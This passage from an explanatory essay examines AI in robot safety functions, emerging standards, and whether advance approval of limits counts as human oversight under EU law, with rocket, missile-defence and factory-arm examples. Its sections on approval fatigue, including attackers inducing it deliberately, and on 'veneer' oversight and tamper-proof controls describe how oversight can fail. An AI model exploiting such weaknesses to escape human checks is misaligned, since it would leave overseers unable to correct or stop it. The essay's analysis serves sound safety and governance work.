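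Agility Robotics expects that robots in shops and homes will need much stronger evidence of safety than robots among trained workers. It wants the coming standard on AI in safety functions to require developers to measure how well an AI performs its safety task and how well they can detect its failures, and to keep monitoring the robot after delivery. Monitoring matters because a detector tested in summer may have to detect people in winter coats a few months later.

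The existing guidance is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and from AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The verified guard belongs to the second group, while a trained model that detects people and triggers the brakes belongs to the first and is harder to justify. Nemko, a testing and certification company, explains that TR 5469 imposes no requirements.

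Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to impose them. According to DIN's German project listing, *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will set requirements for all three uses, alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on that part's committee draft in April 2026. Until the specification is final, a manufacturer that puts AI inside a safety function has to agree with its certifier on what evidence is sufficient.

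NVIDIA leads the work on TS 22440, sells safety hardware for robots and runs an accredited laboratory that inspects products built on that hardware. Agility is using the laboratory for its Digit robot. An outside certifier such as TÜV Rheinland still makes the final decision, which is important because NVIDIA is both inspector and supplier.

*China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (Xinhua, 2026) reports on a draft that sets this target for 2028 and includes test methods and safety. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that key safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology.

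Some future standards may include failure rates that testers can measure. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) quotes a researcher on a planned international standard for AI in cars. He gives a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for autonomous driving, which the standard would divide among the AI subsystems. By the 3/n bound, 30,000 hours without a failure would support the overall limit, and 30 cars could drive that in 1,000 hours each. If ten subsystems shared the limit equally, each would need 300,000 hours without a failure. The overall limit is at least 100 times looser than level d.

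### What a safety case must contain

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough for a particular job in a particular place. For an approved envelope, it should contain:

1. The envelope itself, as limits that sensors can check, with the loads, people and surroundings it covers.
2. The longest measured delay from sensor to brake under full load, and proof that a watchdog stops the machine if the delay grows.
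3. The stopping distance with the heaviest permitted load and worn brakes.
4. The result of every injected fault, alone and in combination, including the shortest lead time and any missed hazard.
5. A calculated failure rate for the safety hardware and, for any AI in the safety function, a measured miss rate with its upper bound.
6. The failures that the policy and the guard could share, and the separate measure that protects people from each.
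7. A tested exit for every phase of the work, including the random withdrawals of authority that Gill-Lakhowal proposes.
8. The rate of false stops in ordinary work, and what workers do when the machine stops.
9. The changes, such as a new model, gripper or shelf layout, after which the approval lapses until somebody has repeated the affected tests.

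## Whether approval in advance counts as human oversight

A safety case can show that the example arm stops in time without human help and still leave open whether anyone oversees the arm. This matters because EU law requires human oversight of some AI systems, and because somebody has to be accountable if the arm injures someone.

Some people hold that a person oversees a machine only if she can change what it is doing now. If she approved a motion yesterday and can't stop it today, in their view she has only predicted what the machine will do, and she may be wrong. Others hold that a person controls a machine by setting limits beforehand and inspecting the results afterwards, as a manager does with staff whose work she doesn't watch. They add that limiting a robot's speed protects people better than a stop button nobody can reach in time.

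One accident can test both views. The example arm is carrying a part along its approved line at 1 m/s when a clamp on the bench breaks and a steel fixture springs into the arm's path, 20 cm ahead of the tip. The arm hits the fixture 200 ms later and drives it into a technician's fingers. Nobody had foreseen that the clamp might break. The guard does not brake because it tracks only people, and the technician's hand is far enough away for the arm to pass. The supervisor needs one second to respond, so she would start the brakes 0.8 s after the impact. The guard can stop the arm within 15 cm, so it could have prevented the injury if its designers had made it track fixtures too.

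### Control through limits set beforehand

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defends the second view, but only as a complement to the power to intervene. AI agents act in long streams of small steps. Approving each step would defeat the purpose of delegating the work, and reviewing only the overall pattern would reveal some harms too late. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, setting out the agent's purposes, the boundaries on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle what to do, and when it must hand control back to a person. After each run, the person inspects the record and revises the agenda. The example arm's approval, with its path, tolerances and expiry time, would supply most of the boundaries.

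The account builds on "meaningful human control", a standard that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. The first of the standard's two conditions, tracking, requires the machine's behaviour to depend on the relevant people's reasons, so that it would have acted differently if their reasons had been different. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the machine to understand it and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to act while the machine is moving.

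A self-driving car can brake, merge and give way correctly and still fail at tracking if it ignores the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues argue that the machine must be given such longer-term reasons before it acts, because nobody can supply them one manoeuvre at a time.

In the accident, the arm met the tracking condition only in part. It would have stopped for a hand, but not for an object that it could push into a hand. It is also unclear whose reasons the arm was tracking, since everyone has a reason to avoid injuries. Baum and colleagues answer that this depends on people's roles. The engineer in charge of the arm's safety has a duty to the people at the bench that a visitor doesn't have.

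The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that people have to answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody had that opportunity in the 200 ms of the accident. Maximilian Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. The engineers had weeks to consider what might move on the bench, so on his view they owe an explanation even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability", after offences for which the law requires no proof of fault. Being answerable doesn't make the engineers blameworthy, because they may be able to justify the limits they set or show that they couldn't have known about the gap.

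Applied to the accident, the account gives different answers depending on what investigators find:

| What investigators find | Who has to answer | Whether blame is likely |
|---|---|---|
| The limits were reasonable, and no clamp had failed before | The people who set the limits | No, if they can justify the limits |
| Earlier records showed loose clamps, but nobody read them | The people who should have inspected the records | Yes |
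| The approval required a clear bench, but the guard's software ignored the condition | The manufacturer | Yes, if proper testing would have revealed the error |

Baum and colleagues' account of oversight fits a fast robot less well than their main example, a software agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. If the agent turns down too many students who ask for meetings, she can notice the pattern after a week and revise her instructions. If a robot arm injures a technician, revising its limits afterwards protects only the technicians who come after. Inspection therefore has to begin with simulated runs and near misses. Baum and colleagues do allow for tests in simulation, and they argue that companies should put off using a high-risk agent if they can't meet the conditions for overseeing it.

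### Separating control from oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control means operational measures, taken before or during use, that prevent failures. Oversight means reviews after the fact, along with policy and governance work, that detect failures, repair the damage or give companies a reason to avoid further failures. Under these definitions, approving the arm's envelope and enforcing it with a guard is control, while reading the logs is oversight.

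Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person watches the machine and steps in when needed. This works only if the person understands the machine and has time to act before the harm occurs. A car's fuel injection, for example, is too fast for this, so engineers control it through strict limits instead. Such limits are enough on their own only if the engineers have covered every relevant scenario.

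The example arm's engineers had not anticipated a moving fixture, because their model of the bench contained none. Their control of the arm therefore did not cover this hazard, and oversight could begin only after the injury. The supervisor at the stop button added no protection against it. If the factory had named her as its safeguard, it would have had what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer" of human oversight.

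The two papers disagree more about terminology than about how the arm should be managed. Under both, people would set limits, inspect results and admit when this isn't enough. But the terminology matters when a law requires "oversight", because a company could present its approved limits as oversight in Baum and colleagues' sense but not in Manheim and Homewood's. The stricter terminology has the practical advantage of making the factory specify which job each person does.

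Someone who insists on the power to intervene can accept all this and demand a slower arm. With a fixture 20 cm away, the arm would have to move at just under 0.2 m/s, a fifth of its normal speed. This position is consistent, and the slower speed may be acceptable for some tasks. It also implies that nobody oversees the arm during a single motion at normal speed, even if a person sits beside the stop button.

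### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists what the design must allow overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

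The words "in use" make it hard to argue that advance approval alone satisfies the article. Baum and colleagues consider their account compatible with Article 14 and match its parts to the abilities on this list. The match is weakest for the stop function, because changing the limits before the next run doesn't interrupt the current one. To interrupt it, their account has to rely on tripwires and handovers to a person, which are forms of intervention. However, the article doesn't require the stop function to prevent every injury, and the measures it does require must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The most plausible reading is that a fast robot arm would need both a working stop function and limits that protect people when nobody can stop it in time.

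Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits AI agents at all. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified its trigger beforehand, and reversing an action requires a safe state to return to. A robot arm is an easier case than most software agents, because engineers can define the trigger as a distance and the arm can usually stand still. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Act requires little of deployers, the companies that use these systems. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige them to carry out the measures the provider specifies. Baum and colleagues are more optimistic and suggest that setting an agent's limits could fall under the deployer's existing duties.

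The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law.

The Omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, so Article 14 will not apply directly to a robot arm. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the wording, which requires a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation takes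 effect on 20 January 2027, so for about a year and a half it may apply to new robots without any equivalent of Article 14.

The new requirements will cover AI that serves as a safety component. The Omnibus excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or performance, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger people. The arm's manufacturer might argue that its learned policy falls outside this definition because the guard makes the policy's mistakes harmless, but the accident with the fixture shows that this harmlessness would be hard to prove.

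The Machinery Regulation describes emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them" (EUR-Lex, 2026). It requires no emergency stop on a machine where one would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on the supervisor's button to make up for a missing guard.

The regulation also requires a control system with "self-evolving" behaviour to keep the machine within a defined task and movement space, and to let people correct the machine at all times. It isn't obvious that a learned policy counts as self-evolving once its training has ended. For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless trucks, the regulation provides for a supervisor who receives information and alerts but doesn't have to watch continuously. From a distance, she may only stop the machine, start it or send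 it to a safe position. The machine must not run while this supervisory function is off. A walking humanoid would count as mobile, unlike an arm bolted to a bench.

### Defined intervention points

Researchers who study AI agents have reached a similar compromise. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets priorities for AI safety research and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents acknowledges that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of steps. The report calls for human decisions at defined intervention points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

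Guidance from the Singapore government calls for approval of high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has singled out. For the example arm, a person might approve the first run with a new tool, any irreversible cut, and any plan that differs sharply from earlier ones. The arm could carry ordinary parts within the envelope without further approval. None of these approval points falls within the 200 ms of the accident, and the last useful one came when somebody approved the layout of the bench.

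Bengio and colleagues also want people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, using controls that the agent can't tamper with. This is easier with software, which can wait while somebody reads a request, and developers can group its actions so that a user can undo them together. For a fast robot, "at any point" can only mean that the stop function always works, because a person may still use it too late.

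Another proposal is to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This needs care with robots because, by the 3/n bound, an arm that has completed 1,000 runs without a failure could still fail about once an hour at 360 runs an hour.

### Rockets and missile defence

A rocket that veers off course can fall on a town, so launch ranges need a way to end the flight. For decades, a range safety officer watched the tracking data and could send a destruct command by radio. On many newer rockets, onboard computers make this decision. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. The computers keep calculating where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped, and end the flight if that point crosses a boundary set before launch. If they lose track of the rocket's position, they let it continue only until it could endanger a protected area.

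Late in a rocket's ascent, its predicted impact point can move several kilometres a second. At 5 km/s, an officer who needed three seconds to respond would have to act while that point was still 15 km from the boundary, and might destroy a rocket that was about to correct its course.

Even when an officer sends the command to end a flight, a rule written earlier may determine the decision. In May 2017, range officers in New Zealand ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron because they had lost reliable position data. The rocket had been flying normally, and the company later traced the loss to ground equipment that a contractor had misconfigured.

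Delegating the decision takes a lot of work from the people who write the rules, who have to model how the rocket could fail, where the debris would land and how long the system takes to act. US rules limit the risk to the public to one expected casualty in 10,000 launches. Engineers must also check that the computers have the right boundaries for that day's flight and that the system can end the flight as planned. On Starship's first full test flight in April 2023, the onboard system fired its explosive charges, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX had to requalify the system before the next flight.

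The launch range precedent supports delegating the decision. It doesn't show that a factory's rules will work as well, because a factory can't clear a technician from her bench the way a range clears ships and aircraft from the area below.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, keeps a larger role for people during operation. The 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. The directive exempts from these reviews human-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects such as missiles and not people. If a ship detects an incoming missile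 3 km away, flying at 300 m/s, its crew has ten seconds to respond, and several missiles may arrive together.

Human supervision here means that operators must be able to step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The people who set the rules must limit each engagement in time and area to match the commander's intentions, and have the weapon tested under realistic conditions. They must also give trained operators clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. If the weapon can't keep to its limits, it must stop or get further input from the operator.

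The power to intervene doesn't make up for badly chosen limits. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The soldiers could have held their fire, but a British board of inquiry found that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. It also found that the computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.

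### Approval by habit

Approving limits can count as oversight only if the approver reads them. The example arm's approvals expire after ten seconds, so a supervisor who approved each plan separately would approve 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. If one plan in 1,000 had a flaw, she would see about three flawed plans per shift and would probably soon stop checking. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity both describe this approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause it on purpose. Baum and colleagues accept that their own agendas and inspection records could end up being done only for show.

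The usual reply is to seek fewer and better approvals. Microsoft, for example, has argued that agents should refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to people. In a factory, an engineer could spend an hour defining the envelope for a whole job, and software could then check each plan against it. She would have time to think about clamps, but if she overlooked one, the envelope would be wrong in every run.

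The factory can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention by slipping flawed plans in among the real ones, just as airports test screeners by adding images of fictitious weapons to baggage scans. Catching the first 20 flawed plans would prove little, so the factory would have to keep testing.

People may also change how they oversee machines as they gain experience. According to measurements by Anthropic that Bengio and colleagues cite, experienced users of software agents approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agents more often. This is encouraging for software, but an interruption usually comes too late to prevent a collision with a fast robot arm. It can still stop a job that is going wrong slowly.

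### Blame for the person at the button

Unlike the Tempe safety driver, the supervisor could have done everything right and still been too late. The arm needed 10 cm of the 20 cm to brake, so she would have had to start the brakes within 0.1 s. If the factory's accident report blamed her for failing to press the stop button, that would be unfair and would leave the guard unchanged.

Responsibility should therefore lie with the people who set the limits, which requires a record of who they were. Manheim and Homewood offer a form for documenting each safeguard. It covers the risks the safeguard addresses, when it acts, what people do, what it depends on, how it can fail and when somebody will review it. The form has no line for the name of the person who approved the safeguard, and a factory would do well to add one. For the accident, the record might look like this:

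| Decision | Who approved it | What that person has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The guard tracks only people | The manufacturer's safety engineer | Why it ignores objects that could hurt people |
| The arm may pass the clamps at 1 m/s | The factory's process engineer | What she expected to happen if a clamp broke |
| Technicians inspect the clamps once a year | The maintenance manager | Whether clamps had worked loose before |
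| A supervisor watches the arm | The site manager | Which hazards she would have time to stop |

When four people are named on the record, each can blame the other three. Baum and colleagues reply that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce the others', so all four can owe a full explanation. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle who should compensate the technician.

The people named must also have had the power to refuse. If the process engineer wanted a lower speed and her manager overruled her, the manager's name belongs beside the speed limit. The supervisor remains responsible for whatever she had time to do. If she noticed a loose clamp an hour before the accident and let the arm keep running, she has to explain why.
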